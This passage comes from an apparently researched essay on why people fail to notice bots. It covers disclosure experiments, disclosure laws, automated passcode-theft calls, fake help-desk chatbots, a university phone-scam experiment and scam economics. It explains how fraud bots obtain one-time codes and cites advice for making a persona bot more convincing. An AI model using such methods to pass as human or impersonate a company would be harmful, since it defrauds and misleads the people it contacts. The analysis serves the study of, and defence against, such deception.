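A later field experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. A voice bot called each driver, asked whether he still drove a certain route, and offered a load.

The standard bot introduced itself as "the dispatcher from Yunyou Logistics". A second version first called itself "an AI customer service", then said it was the dispatcher after the driver replied. Some versions added interjections such as "eh" and "well", or fillers such as "that, uh…", which people use while they think and a program doesn't need. Xu and colleagues give the full results in an online appendix. The table shows the differences from the standard bot in percentage points.

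| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (no clear effect) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (no clear effect) | +15.0 |

The disclosure made about 11 in every 100 drivers leave the call, but interest in the load hardly changed. Given the margin of error, interest is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 2.5 points. Perhaps most of the drivers who left when they heard "AI" would have turned the load down anyway.

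The hesitant voice raised drivers' interest by more than the disclosure lowered it. But among drivers who heard both interjections and fillers, the response rate was still about 5.5 percentage points lower if the bot had also disclosed that it was a machine. Xu and colleagues think the human touches increased trust, and they found that drivers told the more human-sounding bots more about themselves. Another possibility is that an "um" makes people forget an announcement from a few seconds earlier, especially when the bot then claims to be a dispatcher. The experiment did not test what the drivers believed.

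The platform adopted the human-like features. Among 572 drivers whom the bot called before and after the change, responses rose by about 7 points and interest by about 12. This comparison had no control group, so other changes on the platform may have contributed, but the result is consistent with the experiment.

The drivers had less reason than the loan customers to care who was calling. The bot told them about paid work, and a person would discuss the price with them later. They could show interest without committing to anything, while the loan customers had to decide during the call. This difference may explain much of why loan sales fell by 80% while the drivers' interest did not clearly fall.

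### When customers learn that people are involved

By contrast, Schanke, Burtch and Ray found no evidence in controlled experiments that disclosing that a voice agent was autonomous affected trust. They used an investment game, which measures trust by whether people will put money at risk with a partner, in this case the voice agent. This doesn't contradict the loan experiment, because people who have agreed to take part in a game may be more relaxed about a machine than people whose lender has just phoned them.

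Gnewuch and colleagues studied the opposite disclosure in customer-service chats where a bot handled routine requests and passed harder ones to an employee. In a field experiment and an online experiment, they told some customers that people worked alongside the bot. Those customers wrote more as they would to a person, because they wanted to make a good impression on whoever might be reading.

This created more work for the employees because the bot could handle fewer messages by itself. A company with a hybrid bot therefore has a reason to hide its staff, the reverse of the incentive to hide a sales bot. The result also fits the curtness Luo and colleagues observed. People seem to make less effort when they think no person is listening, so a disclosed bot may have a harder conversation than one that passes for a person.

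### Has the penalty shrunk?

Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the penalty may have shrunk. Later studies did find smaller effects, but they used different tasks and measures. The truck-driver study is also older than its publication date suggests, since its follow-up data end in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

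Studies with large language models have mostly addressed other questions. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested AI sales agents on commercial websites, but both versions identified themselves as AI in the greeting, so the study cannot show how much they would have sold without this disclosure. The paper cites the 2019 experiment as the reason to expect that disclosure reduced their sales somewhat.

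In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, others saw a disclosure that it was trying to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Even in the control group, 98% correctly answered afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so almost nobody could have learned anything new from the AI label. The disclosure of persuasive intent, however, made the chatbot less persuasive. A political discussion in a study is very different from an unexpected sales call, and people have more reason to expect a machine when they type to a chatbot than when they hear a voice on the phone.

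Labels may also fail when they concern the seller's motives. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which language models steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Participants could keep the product they had chosen or take a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed that they were studying manipulation by AI, the share who kept the product fell by 5 percentage points among people who had seen explicit labels during the task, and by almost the same amount among people who had seen no disclosure. If the labels had already made the persuasion clear, the later explanation should have changed fewer minds among the people who saw them.

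The penalty varies with the situation and can be close to zero when people already know they are using AI or have little at stake. But none of these studies repeated the 2019 sales call with and without a disclosure, so they don't show that the penalty for that kind of call has shrunk.

### The incentive to conceal, and the laws against it

The Fox School headlined its release on the loan experiment with the lesson a sales manager would draw, recommending chatbots "provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot". A company that disclosed its bot at the start would lose most of the bot's sales, while a competitor that kept quiet would lose none. Luo and colleagues suggest disclosing late, which protects the sales but gives customers the information when it is less useful to them. A legal duty to disclose at the start removes the quiet competitor's advantage, provided that regulators enforce it against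 everyone.

California passed such a law, Senate Bill 1001, in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable, but JDI's two-letter label would very probably not have met that standard.

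The law has large gaps. It applies to automated online accounts, so it doesn't cover telephone calls like the ones in the loan experiment. It might not cover a hybrid bot either, because it applies only to accounts that run with substantially no human involvement. Online platforms have no duty to police bots that other people run on them. A company might also argue that its bot misled customers only about who was talking, not about the product.

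The statute sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on California's general consumer-protection law. The FTC relied on similar general rules against JDI and Ashley Madison's owner. The soundboard rules are mainly about consent and don't clearly fill the gap for telephone calls.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It covers speech as well as text, is not limited to selling or elections, and doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. Companies that provide an AI system meant to interact with people must design it so that those people learn clearly, and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. That timing rules out the late disclosure that Luo and colleagues suggest.

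The duty does not apply if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A company with a plainly synthetic voice, like the Chinese debt caller's, could try to rely on this exemption, but that would be harder for a company whose bot says "um". The duty also does not apply to systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, unless the public uses them to report one.

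The Act may not cover some of the crudest bots, because its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only follow rules written by people. Lenny's server is such a program, and Sendit's stock messages probably came from one. The Act would probably cover a caller that uses machine learning to understand speech.

These transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as *Selling in the Wild* also states. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. A company that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms. By December 2026, national authorities had been able to enforce it for only four months.

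## Bots that posed as banks and customer service

The customers who bought loans from Luo and colleagues' undisclosed bot knew which company was calling but probably didn't realize they were talking to a machine. When criminals imitate banks and help desks, victims often make the opposite mistake. They know at once that a recorded voice or chat window is automated, but believe it belongs to their bank. Recognizing the automation doesn't protect them, because real companies use automated calls and chat windows too.

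### Calls that asked for a passcode

Many websites ask for a second proof of identity after the password, often a short code, called a one-time password (OTP), sent by text message or generated by a phone app. A thief who has only the customer's regular password can't log in. KrebsOnSecurity (February 2021) reported on OTP Agency, a service that telephoned people to get these codes. The seller boasted of "a very believable script".

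The person who answered the call heard an automated warning about unauthorised activity on their account. The voice then asked them to key in a code from their phone "for authentication purposes" (KrebsOnSecurity, September 2021). Anyone who did so passed the code to a criminal who already had their password. The victim replied only with digits, so the program never had to hold a conversation in which it might give a stupid answer.

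By then the security company Intel 471 had found several competing services. Users of one claimed that it worked about 80% of the time when the victim answered the call and the criminal's stolen information was accurate. Because that figure excludes other calls and comes from satisfied customers, it is weak evidence of how often people complied. Intel 471 had also seen criminals get into accounts at eight Canadian banks, which is better evidence that some attacks worked but doesn't show how many failed.

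### What police and prosecutors counted

In January 2025, a London court sentenced three men who had pleaded guilty to offences connected with OTP Agency. Britain's National Crime Agency believes the service's users may have targeted more than 12,500 people with over 65,000 calls between September 2019 and March 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Three sentenced over OTP.Agency MFA fraud service*. Officers recovered scripts for impersonating Visa, Mastercard, the tax authority HMRC and several phone and television companies.

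5KBW's *Cyber criminals sentenced at Snaresbrook* (2025), from the prosecuting barrister's chambers, gives a similar number of calls but puts them between March and October 2021. The agency's dates are more likely to be right, because OTP Agency went offline within hours of the February article. The figures cover calls and targets, so they don't show how many people gave up a code. The average target got about five calls, perhaps because many people didn't pick up, or because criminals called back people who had already complied.

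British police said criminals had used a later service, JokerOTP, more than 28,000 times in 13 countries over two years and had allegedly stolen at least $10 million, according to The Record's *Dutch police arrest 21-year-old for alleged involvement in JokerOTP password stealer* (2026). That is an average of roughly $360 per use, including the uses that yielded nothing. But automated calls may not account for all of the money, because the platform also had fake login pages and the security company Bitdefender described attackers who posed as customer-service staff.

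The largest losses came through iSpoof, a website that let fraudsters display a bank's telephone number when they called. *Man jailed for role in running website involved in multi-million-pound fraud* (2023), a statement by the Crown Prosecution Service, puts them at more than £43 million in the UK and at least £100 million worldwide. Human callers carried out most of this fraud, so these figures don't measure the damage done by bots. Some gangs used both human callers and automated messages. ROCU, the network of British regional organised crime units, describes one whose members appeared in court in July 2026. Its leader employed women to make the calls, and the gang also sent texts and automated messages similar to those from real financial institutions. Victims lost up to £277,000.

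The iSpoof figures give a rough idea of how many people such calls defraud. Sophos' *Phone scamming kingpin gets 13 years for running iSpoof service* reports the Metropolitan Police's estimate that about 10% of the 3.5 million calls to UK numbers lasted more than a minute, and that these longer calls reached 200,000 people. The police also gave a total reported loss of £48 million and an average of £10,000, which implies that about 4,800 people reported losses, or roughly one in 40 of those who stayed on the line for more than a minute. The true share must be higher, since many victims never report the fraud.

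### Chat windows that imitated DHL and Facebook

In March 2022 the security company Trustwave, now part of LevelBlue, caught an email made to look as if it came from the delivery company DHL. LevelBlue's *Interactive Phishing* shows what happened to recipients who followed the email's links. A chat window asked them to confirm a tracking number, showed them a photograph of the parcel, and asked whether they wanted it delivered to their home or their office. They answered by clicking an option, and the program had a fixed reply for each one. Because the chat worked by clicking, they could not have tested it with random keystrokes, which is how Epstein exposed Ivana.

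The site then showed a fake CAPTCHA, which was only a picture of some numbers. Further pages asked for an email password, card details and finally a code from the customer's phone. LevelBlue found the last request surprising because the site had never asked for a phone number. Many customers would probably not have been surprised, since their own banks send them such codes when they pay by card. The page rejected random codes until the fifth attempt and then reported success.

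Customers already expect a company's chatbot to be rigid and unhelpful, so a fake help desk hardly needs an excuse for its limits, such as Lenny's old age. SecurityWeek's *Phishers Add Chatbot to the Phishing Lure* calls real customer service chatbots "annoying, but something we must navigate" and suggests that the criminals hoped this resignation would make people less attentive. It reports that Trustwave had found only one sample, so the technique may have been rare at the time.

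LevelBlue's *Interactive Phishing Mark II* describes a second example, which followed within months. An email warned the owner of a Facebook page that Facebook was about to remove the page for breaking its rules, and allowed 48 hours to appeal. A link in the email opened a conversation in Messenger, Facebook's messaging service, with an account that posed as the support team. The account had no followers or posts, but it had a "Very Responsive" badge, which Facebook gives to pages that answer at least 90% of messages within 15 minutes. A bot that replies to everyone instantly could easily earn the badge, so automation probably made the fake account look more official.

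The bot sent the user to a page that asked for contact details, a password and then a six-digit code, with a timer counting down. The page accepted any number as the code. The user was then taken to a page of Facebook's real help centre, so they had little reason to think anything had gone wrong.

By December 2024, criminals were running a fake Facebook help desk that appeared to have live staff. LevelBlue's *Beyond the Chatbot* describes an automated message that promised a support representative before "Joseph Turner" joined the chat. He told the researchers that no Facebook account used the dummy email address they had given, and in another session he asked for their password. If Turner was a person, the scam combined a bot with a human and openly announced the handover. A customer could have correctly told the program from the human and still been wrong about whom they worked for. Criminals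 also still use plain bots. Huntress' *Meta Phishers Abuse Business Account Manager Service* (2026) describes a group that added a Messenger chatbot to its fraud in June 2026.

The Trustwave reports are better supported than the warnings about CyberLover, because the researchers visited the sites and published screenshots and code. The reports show what a victim would have seen, but not how many people completed the steps.

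### An experiment on 3,000 office telephones

The best evidence here is a field experiment at Arizona State University. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues had a computer call 3,000 randomly chosen work numbers of staff and faculty during one week in March 2017. They divided the numbers into ten groups of 300, and none of the staff or faculty knew about the study in advance.

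Everyone who answered heard an announcement that ended by instructing them to press 1 to speak to an agent. Those who pressed it heard "Thank you for holding. Your call will be connected shortly" and a request for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which Americans use as general proof of identity. A researcher's own voice then explained the experiment and asked whether the scam had convinced them.

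Seven groups heard that the call came from the IRS, the US tax agency, about either a lawsuit or unclaimed money. For the other three, the researchers planned to impersonate the university's human resources department. The department objected, so the researchers invented a "W-2 administration office", named after an American tax form. Employees in these groups heard either that they had to update their tax information for the next payroll to go through or that they had earned a bonus. The researchers also varied the voice and the caller ID number. In one group, the caller ID also showed the office's name.

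| Claimed caller | Pretext | Number shown | Voice | Entered digits | "Possibly tricked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | Lawsuit | Washington | Synthetic, male | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| IRS | Lawsuit | Toll-free | Synthetic, male | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| IRS | Lawsuit | Local | Synthetic, male | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| IRS | Lawsuit | Washington | Synthetic, female | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| IRS | Unclaimed money | Washington | Synthetic, male | 0.7% | 0.3% |
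| IRS | Lawsuit | Washington | Human, American accent | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| IRS | Lawsuit | Washington | Human, Indian accent | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| University | Payroll | Local | Synthetic, male | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| University | Payroll | Local, with office name | Synthetic, male | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| University | Bonus | Local | Synthetic, male | 7.3% | 6.0% |

These are shares of all the numbers called, and most calls reached voicemail. Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 148 (58%) then entered digits, although most doubters had already dropped out by not pressing 1.

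To protect the participants, the researchers recorded only that someone had pressed a digit, not which one. Some people later said they had entered false numbers. Tu and colleagues therefore took the 148 people who had pressed a digit, subtracted the 37 who said in the survey that the scam had not convinced them, and called the remaining 111, or 3.7% of the total, "possibly tricked". This estimate is generous because it includes the 76 people who never answered the question. If they were as sceptical as those who did answer, the figure falls to about 2.4%. The estimate may also miss some victims, because people who have just fallen for a scam may prefer to say that they saw through it.

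The claimed caller and its story mattered most. In the main comparison, the university calls possibly tricked 39 of 600 people and the IRS calls 3 of 600. This slightly exaggerates the effect, because the IRS calls showed a Washington number and the university calls a local one. When both showed a local number, the university payroll call still possibly tricked 7% of people and the IRS lawsuit call 2%. Calls from a toll-free number also possibly tricked more people than calls from a Washington one, 12 compared with 2, a barely statistically significant difference.

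No other feature had a clear effect. In their summary, Tu and colleagues call a faked caller ID the key factor, but their own test of a displayed name does not support this. The name raised the count from 21 to 31, which could easily be due to chance. The recorded human voice possibly tricked 6 people and the synthetic one 2. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect of a human voice, but a scam can work without one, since the three most successful groups all heard a synthetic voice.

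The calls used a synthetic voice and told people to press 1, so hardly anyone can have mistaken them for a live colleague. Yet only one of the people who disbelieved the call mentioned the synthetic voice when explaining why. Most said that the IRS or the university would not make a call like this. Many of them had learned about IRS scams from news reports and official warnings, and knowing how an organisation behaves was more useful than recognising a synthetic voice.

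People can make the same mistake with a human caller they know. Tu and colleagues cite an experiment by Aburrous and colleagues in which female co-workers telephoned 50 employees and tried to get their online banking passwords. The employees knew the callers, and 32% handed over their details.

### The alarm, the deadline and the security check

An automated fraud warning is the kind of trigger for suspicion that Levine describes, but people suspect a supposed intruder rather than the caller, who appears to be helping. "Victims think they're protecting themselves by providing information," a Dutch police officer told reporters after the JokerOTP arrest, according to The Record. The warning was partly true, since a criminal was trying to get into the account.

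The request also looks like a precaution, because bank customers often type a code to prove who they are. The request on a fraudulent call differs mainly in who started the contact. Asking for little information can also make the call more convincing. Two of the university employees said they had trusted it because the request was for only the last four digits. Two others distrusted it for the same reason, since a real payroll office would have needed the whole number.

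Short deadlines probably also help the criminal. Bond and DePaulo noted that most lies are exposed by later discovery, and a passcode about to expire or a timer on the screen leaves no time for that. Tu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because all four of their announcements began as an "urgent notice" and demanded immediate action. They compared threats with rewards and found no clear difference, at 23 and 19 people out of 600. So it may matter less whether a message is frightening than whether the supposed sender could plausibly have sent it.

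Brian Krebs, who runs the site KrebsOnSecurity, advises people to hang up on any unexpected caller who wants information and then call the bank themselves. Putting the caller on hold is not enough. Krebs describes a security professional who put a caller on hold and asked his bank, on another line, whether it was already talking to him. The bank said yes, because the fraudsters were on the phone to it, pretending to be him. He went back to the first call and gave them the passcode. Krebs thinks people with less experience of technology are the most likely to fall for passcode calls. He may be right, but he gives no figures, and the man in his example had plenty of experience.

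## The conditions under which people failed to notice

The security professional who gave thieves his passcode knew a lot about fraud, and Epstein knew more about chatbots than almost anyone. Their situations may explain these mistakes, but inexperience does not. Seven conditions recur in the cases, and some matter less than the best-known stories suggest.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "testing" means asking the bot a question or sending it something odd. "Checking" means voicing the doubt or asking somebody else, such as a friend or the bank. CyberLover and the Yahoo chat-room bots are missing because nobody recorded what their users believed.

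| Case | No prompt to think of a machine | Too short or costly to test | Stock phrases or silence normal | Built-in excuse | Wish or fear | Shame or cost in checking | Platform vouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake University user | At first | No | Partly | Rudeness | Anger | No | A real student's account |
| Ashley Madison | Yes | Yes, replies cost money | Yes | Rarely needed | Romance | Yes | Yes |
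| JDI Dating | Yes, apart from a tiny mark | Yes, replies cost money | Yes | None known | Romance | Not known | Yes |
| Sendit | Yes | Yes, single messages | Yes | Anonymity | Curiosity about friends | Some | Yes |
| Ivana | Yes | No | Yes | Poor English | Romance | No | Partly |
| Honeybot | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed | Flirting, on two channels | No | No |
| Samantha West | Until her answers went wrong | No | Yes | Bad line | Weak | No | No |
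| Lenny | Yes | No | Yes | Old age | A sale | Slight | No |
| Undisclosed loan calls | Yes | Yes, about a minute | Yes | None known | A loan | Slight | Their own lender called |
| Passcode calls and fake help desks | No, openly automated | Yes, digits or buttons only | Yes | Rarely needed | Mostly fear | A deadline | Borrowed a real company's name |

Several entries in the table are judgements, and someone who didn't know how each case turned out might have filled in some cells differently. A condition isn't necessary for deception if the table includes a bot that fooled people without it. But the table has few cases where people noticed the bot under the same condition, so it doesn't show how often a condition leads to deception.

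### What happens when a condition is missing

Romantic hope is the easiest condition to rule out as necessary, because Lenny's callers wanted a card number or an appointment, and the Drake user mostly wanted to win an argument. Kushner quotes the chatbot researcher Bruce Wilcox, who thinks that people looking for sexual chat online "don't require a lot of convincing", which may be true of them. All of these people had a goal that kept their attention off the question of who was talking. But nearly everyone who answers a message or makes a call wants something, so having a goal can't explain much by itself.

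People were also fooled when they could have tested the bot, because they didn't think of testing it or thought of it late. Epstein corresponded with one for nearly four months without restrictions, and Lenny's callers could have asked it what day it was.

The bots with strong excuses for their faults, such as Ivana and Lenny, were mostly those that people could question freely. Ashley Madison and JDI charged for replies, Sendit sent single lines, and the passcode callers accepted only digits, so these bots rarely said anything that needed excusing. Restricting the conversation seems to serve the same purpose as excusing a bot's faults. Honeybot needed neither method because a real person wrote most of its replies, and the loan bot probably managed without them because its script covered nearly everything a customer would say in a minute.

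Sahin and colleagues recommend that anyone building a bot like Lenny choose a voice, accent and apparent age that fit together. They also recommend giving the persona several reasons for asking callers to repeat themselves, such as poor hearing, a technical fault or an interruption by someone else in the room. Varying the reasons makes sense, since a caller may accept one bad connection but grow suspicious if the bot keeps using the same excuse.

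Bots could deceive people without a platform's backing, as Lenny did. Such backing probably helped a great deal where it existed, because the platform also controlled what users could compare the bot with. The FTC alleged that messages from engagers on Ashley Madison were "indistinguishable" from those of actual members. In the university telephone experiment, calls supposedly from an employer fooled more people than calls supposedly from a tax agency, even when both showed a local number.

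Shame is often given as the reason Ashley Madison's bots lasted so long. Salon's *The (very human) secret of Ashley Madison's fembot success* (2015) argues that married men in an office would normally have compared their messages, noticed the similarities and told others, but that secrecy prevented this. The men certainly valued secrecy. According to the FTC, 125,714 Americans paid almost $2.4 million in total between December 2012 and December 2015 to have their profiles deleted.

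Comparing notes might have revealed less than Salon suggests. Two men who had each received "hi" from a different woman would have learned nothing unless they also compared how many messages they got and when. Sendit's users had less to hide from each other, yet its fake messages continued for years. Shame probably did more to keep men who had noticed the deception from warning others than to keep men from noticing it.

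In almost every case, nothing prompted people to consider that they might be dealing with a machine, and the bot's words or silences were normal for the setting. The bank calls are a narrow exception, because their targets knew they were hearing a machine but had no reason to doubt that it was the bank's. The loan experiment is the best evidence that prompting people to think of a machine matters, since telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by about 80%. But a vague prompt may not be enough, since the Drake user raised the idea of a robot himself and carried on arguing.

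The second condition is harder to test, because one can nearly always find a reason afterwards why a strange reply seemed normal. The best evidence comes from people who asked about things outside the setting. Samantha West, for example, did well enough on questions about health insurance but failed when asked about tomato soup.

Romantic hope and the fear of being exposed as an adulterer are specific to dating. Charging for replies, which kept people from asking questions, is also typical of dating sites, but the passcode callers prevented questions just as effectively by asking people to press keys.

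### How people found out

An off-topic question was the quickest way to expose a bot, but someone had to think of asking one. Epstein needed only one line of random keystrokes, which he sent after months of letters. The test works only on crude bots. Even the recorded salesman "Jim" had a smooth answer ready when a columnist asked for the capital of Uruguay, and Honeybot would have passed easily because a person would have written its reply.

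TIME's reporters exposed Samantha West by calling back and noticing that she repeated her answers. Repetition gave Lenny away much less often. In 72% of the 200 calls that Sahin and colleagues studied, or about 144, the caller heard at least part of the script again. Eleven callers said they were talking to a recording, and five remarked on the repetitions and said that something was wrong with Lenny. Even if these were 16 different people who had all heard the script repeat, they were only about one in nine of the callers who did. The researchers recommend recording at least twenty lines to delay the repetition, so this clue depends largely on how much material the operator has prepared.

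The man in Orange County became suspicious because women kept writing to him without having looked at his profile. Better-written messages would not have removed that clue, but the company could have done so by making the software open a man's profile before messaging him.

Outside facts can expose a false persona, however convincing its messages are. Kushner joined the site UpForIt and got a message from "Luckygirl" before he had added a photograph or a description. He paid to read it and soon heard from other women. One claimed to be a 33-year-old New Yorker, but an image search showed that her picture was a stock photograph of a porn star. The owner of the rival site Adult Friend Finder and his chief executive showed Kushner a similar example on Fling, another competitor. Fling's owner denied using bots, and Kushner points out that a spammer or an ordinary woman could have borrowed the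 picture.

An image search shows that a photograph belongs to someone else, but not that software is sending the messages. It would also have been less useful on Ashley Madison, which copied pictures from its own inactive members instead of using famous faces. Checking the weather in Nizhny Novgorod was a similarly weak test, because a better correspondent could have explained away the discrepancy. The Sendit test was stronger because nobody else had seen the link, so no friend could have written the replies, however good they were.

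Leaked records and official investigations can expose bots regardless of the quality of the conversation. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2017), filed by lawyers for Ashley Madison's customers, quotes an earlier court order stating that the customers learned of the alleged scheme from analysis of the leaked data. The lawyers had an interest in that account, because a man who had always known about the bots would have a weak claim for fraud. But it agrees with what Christopher Russell told Kushner, and it suggests that some men who paid the company and later sued had not worked out the deception from the messages they received.

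This kind of discovery was slow. At Ashley Madison it took about 13 years and depended on the site being hacked, and the government sued Sendit's maker only after about four years of fake messages.

### Did users know, or not mind?

Kushner raises the possibility that users would not have objected had they known they were talking to bots, contrary to the assumption so far. He suggests that people who were enjoying themselves were easier to dupe, and that the encounters gave them pleasure "bot or no bot". He compares them with men who pay strippers or Tokyo bar hostesses for conversation, and with Tinder users who get a thrill from being notified of a match.

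The comparison with hostess bars is weak, because a customer there knows that the hostess is paid, and he gets his conversation. As far as the evidence goes, most of Ashley Madison's paying customers didn't know about the bots, and an engager normally stopped responding to a man once he had paid. That lack of response also undermines the claim on the blog Fabius Maximus that the case was a sign that bots can "easily become good enough for men", since the men could hardly have been content with a bot that didn't answer them. The Tinder comparison is better, because someone may well enjoy feeling wanted for an evening, and pay for it, even if nothing follows.

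In a more careful version of the argument, Light calls Ashley Madison's bots and fake profiles "speculative devices", because the company hoped they would bring in money but could not fully predict how people would respond. He studied the site using the walkthrough method, which involved registering, reading its public pages and terms, and noting how it tried to steer him. He relied on press reports about the leaked files and didn't examine them himself, because hackers had obtained them illegally.

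Light allows that a user might have known he was talking to a bot, or been happy with erotic chat that never led to a meeting. The company's terms described the fake profiles as entertainment, which would suit such a user. But the welcome page promised "100% like-minded people", and Light concludes that the site led users to expect human encounters. He calls how far users understood that some of the other members were not human, and how they felt about it, "unanswerable in this paper". His study could not have answered these questions, because he interviewed no users and deliberately avoided contact with people on the site.

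Some people in these cases did carry on knowingly. Sahin and colleagues found two callers who realised that Lenny was a recording and said they were still getting paid for the call. Weizenbaum's secretary also knew what ELIZA was. In the loan experiment, however, disclosure would not have hurt sales so badly if most customers had already known or hadn't cared. That result doesn't settle whether people using dating services carried on knowingly, because they may have enjoyed the conversation itself, which is not why people take out loans.

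JDI's subscription figures could have provided a better test. According to Kushner, after JDI settled with the FTC, it put a notice on Flirt Crowd's homepage saying that the site included fictitious profiles, now called "Fantasy Cupids", and that writing to one would not lead to a meeting. Steady subscriptions among people who read the notice would be good evidence that many users didn't mind the fictitious profiles. But no figures from before and after the notice are available, and some users may have overlooked this notice too.

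### What payments, complaints and lawsuits can show

A man who pays to write to one particular woman probably believes that she exists, but he may be knowingly paying for a fantasy. Repeat purchases on Ashley Madison are just as ambiguous, since a returning customer may have met a real woman, enjoyed the flirting or still been hoping for his first reply.

A complaint is evidence that a user minded. Russell wanted his $100 back as a matter of principle and told Kushner that a site shouldn't take people's money "when nobody is on the other end of it". But users who didn't complain may have been content or too embarrassed to say so, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the share who objected.

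The American lawsuits over Ashley Madison show how strong the embarrassment was. About 40 of the roughly 50 plaintiffs sued as "John Doe" or a similar pseudonym, according to Fortune (2016). Judge John Ross accepted that being named as a user would cause more than common embarrassment, but he ruled that the 42 people who wanted to represent the other customers had to give their names or become ordinary members of the class (Insurance Journal, *Plaintiffs Suing Dating Site Ashley Madison Over Data Breach Must Identify Themselves*, 2016). The final settlement lists 18 people by name. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2017), many lawyers had refused the case because they expected the plaintiffs' wish for anonymity to cause trouble.

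The company argued that its terms had disclosed the engagers, and it settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement created an $11.2 million fund, mainly because of the data breach. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement*, customers could also claim up to $500 for credits if they had a "good faith belief" that they had spent them communicating with bots.

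Even an exact number of claims would not show how many men the bots had deceived or how many had been happy with what they got. Claims depended on what a customer believed in 2017, after two years of news about the bots, so a man who had suspected them all along could claim in good faith, and a man who had been completely fooled might still be unsure which women were fake. The court also noted that many customers were reluctant to submit claims or did not want anyone to contact them, and it let leftover money go to charity partly for that reason.

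A man may also have enjoyed his evening while being deceived about whether the woman existed. It seems likely that some users knew they were talking to a chatbot, some didn't care and many were deceived, but the evidence doesn't show the proportions.

### The people nobody counted

To work out how often a bot fooled people, we would need to know how many people it reached and how many of them concluded it was a machine, including those who left without saying so. The second number isn't available for any of the cases. Humphrys mentions people who backed off from his program at once but doesn't count them. About 30% of the people Honeybot greeted on the English dating channel never replied, but they may have recognised a bot, been busy or disliked the greeting.

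The Ashley Madison totals are large but have the same gap, because nobody knows why most of the men never paid. The two telephone field experiments are much better evidence because they counted everyone who was called. But one measured sales and the other measured whether people believed a caller's story, so neither measured whether people detected a machine.

The bots that became known may not be typical either. A bot that fooled nobody would seldom earn enough to interest a regulator, and few people would post a recording of a caller who hangs up on Lenny after ten seconds. Leaving out such failures makes scripted bots look more deceptive than they were. But bots that nobody exposed are also missing from the record, and some may have been more convincing than Ivana. Marc Lesnick, who organises a trade show for the dating industry, told Kushner that fake profiles were "definitely pervasive"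 but would not name any companies, because some of them came to his event. There is no good way to tell which of the two gaps is larger.

### Susceptible people or susceptible situations

After the leak, Salon asked what had gone wrong with society if 40 million people either could not tell they were involved with a program or were "too besotted by the technology to care". That figure is Ashley Madison's advertised membership, so it includes people who never paid, women whom the bots mostly ignored, and accounts with no real person behind them. Neither explanation covers the most common situation on the site, in which a man read a short greeting that a real woman could easily have sent.

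The experiments are stronger evidence that the situation was to blame, because the calls were assigned at random. The university employees who got the payroll call should have been about as gullible as those who got the lawsuit call, so the difference in results probably came from the call. The same reasoning applies to the loan customers, who bought far less often if they were first told that the caller was a machine.

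People still differ, since most of those who received the payroll call did not fall for it and the strangers who met Humphrys's program reacted in different ways. But we can learn little from the cases about who is easier to fool, and they are evidence against the obvious guesses, loneliness and inexperience. Steve Baker, an FTC investigator, told Kushner that many people think "this only happens to dumb people" and that "you can't tell" when you are talking to a bot. He is right to reject the belief that only dumb people are fooled, but "you can't tell" goes too far, because people could often tell once they had a reason to look.

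Any claim about how susceptible someone is to bots should therefore specify the bot, the setting and the stakes. The 5.5% figure for Lenny, for example, applies to salespeople and fraudsters at work. The same salesman might do much better or much worse at home in the evening, when a bot posing as a local woman messages him.

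## Why crude bots could still make money

Most people who met these bots never paid, but an operator needed only enough money from the few who did to cover the cost of dealing with everyone else. Because of that cost, a message that hardly anyone believes can earn more than a convincing one. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument about scammers who do the talking themselves, so applying it to bots requires some care.

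### Why a scammer might want to be disbelieved

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines emails that offer a share of a fortune to anyone who first pays some fees. In one online collection, 51% of the emails placed the fortune in Nigeria and another 34% elsewhere in West Africa. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, so Herley asks why scammers who make up corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes don't also name a different country.

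Herley points out that sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, sometimes with phone calls. Someone who writes back for two weeks and then refuses to wire the money has wasted the scammer's time. A story that most readers find ridiculous keeps such people from replying, and the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay. Herley thinks a more plausible email would almost certainly attract more people who pay, but also so many who don't that it would earn less.

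### A worked example

Suppose a scammer contacts N people, and a share d of them would pay if he pursued them to the end. A share t of those who would pay reply to the first message, and so does a share f of those who would not. Each reply costs him C in effort, and each payer brings in G. Then:

Profit = N[d·t·G − (d·t + (1 − d)·f)·C]

The first part is the money from payers, and the second is the cost of talking to everyone who replies. Herley's version gives the same result but defines G as the money from a payer minus the cost of that payer's conversation.

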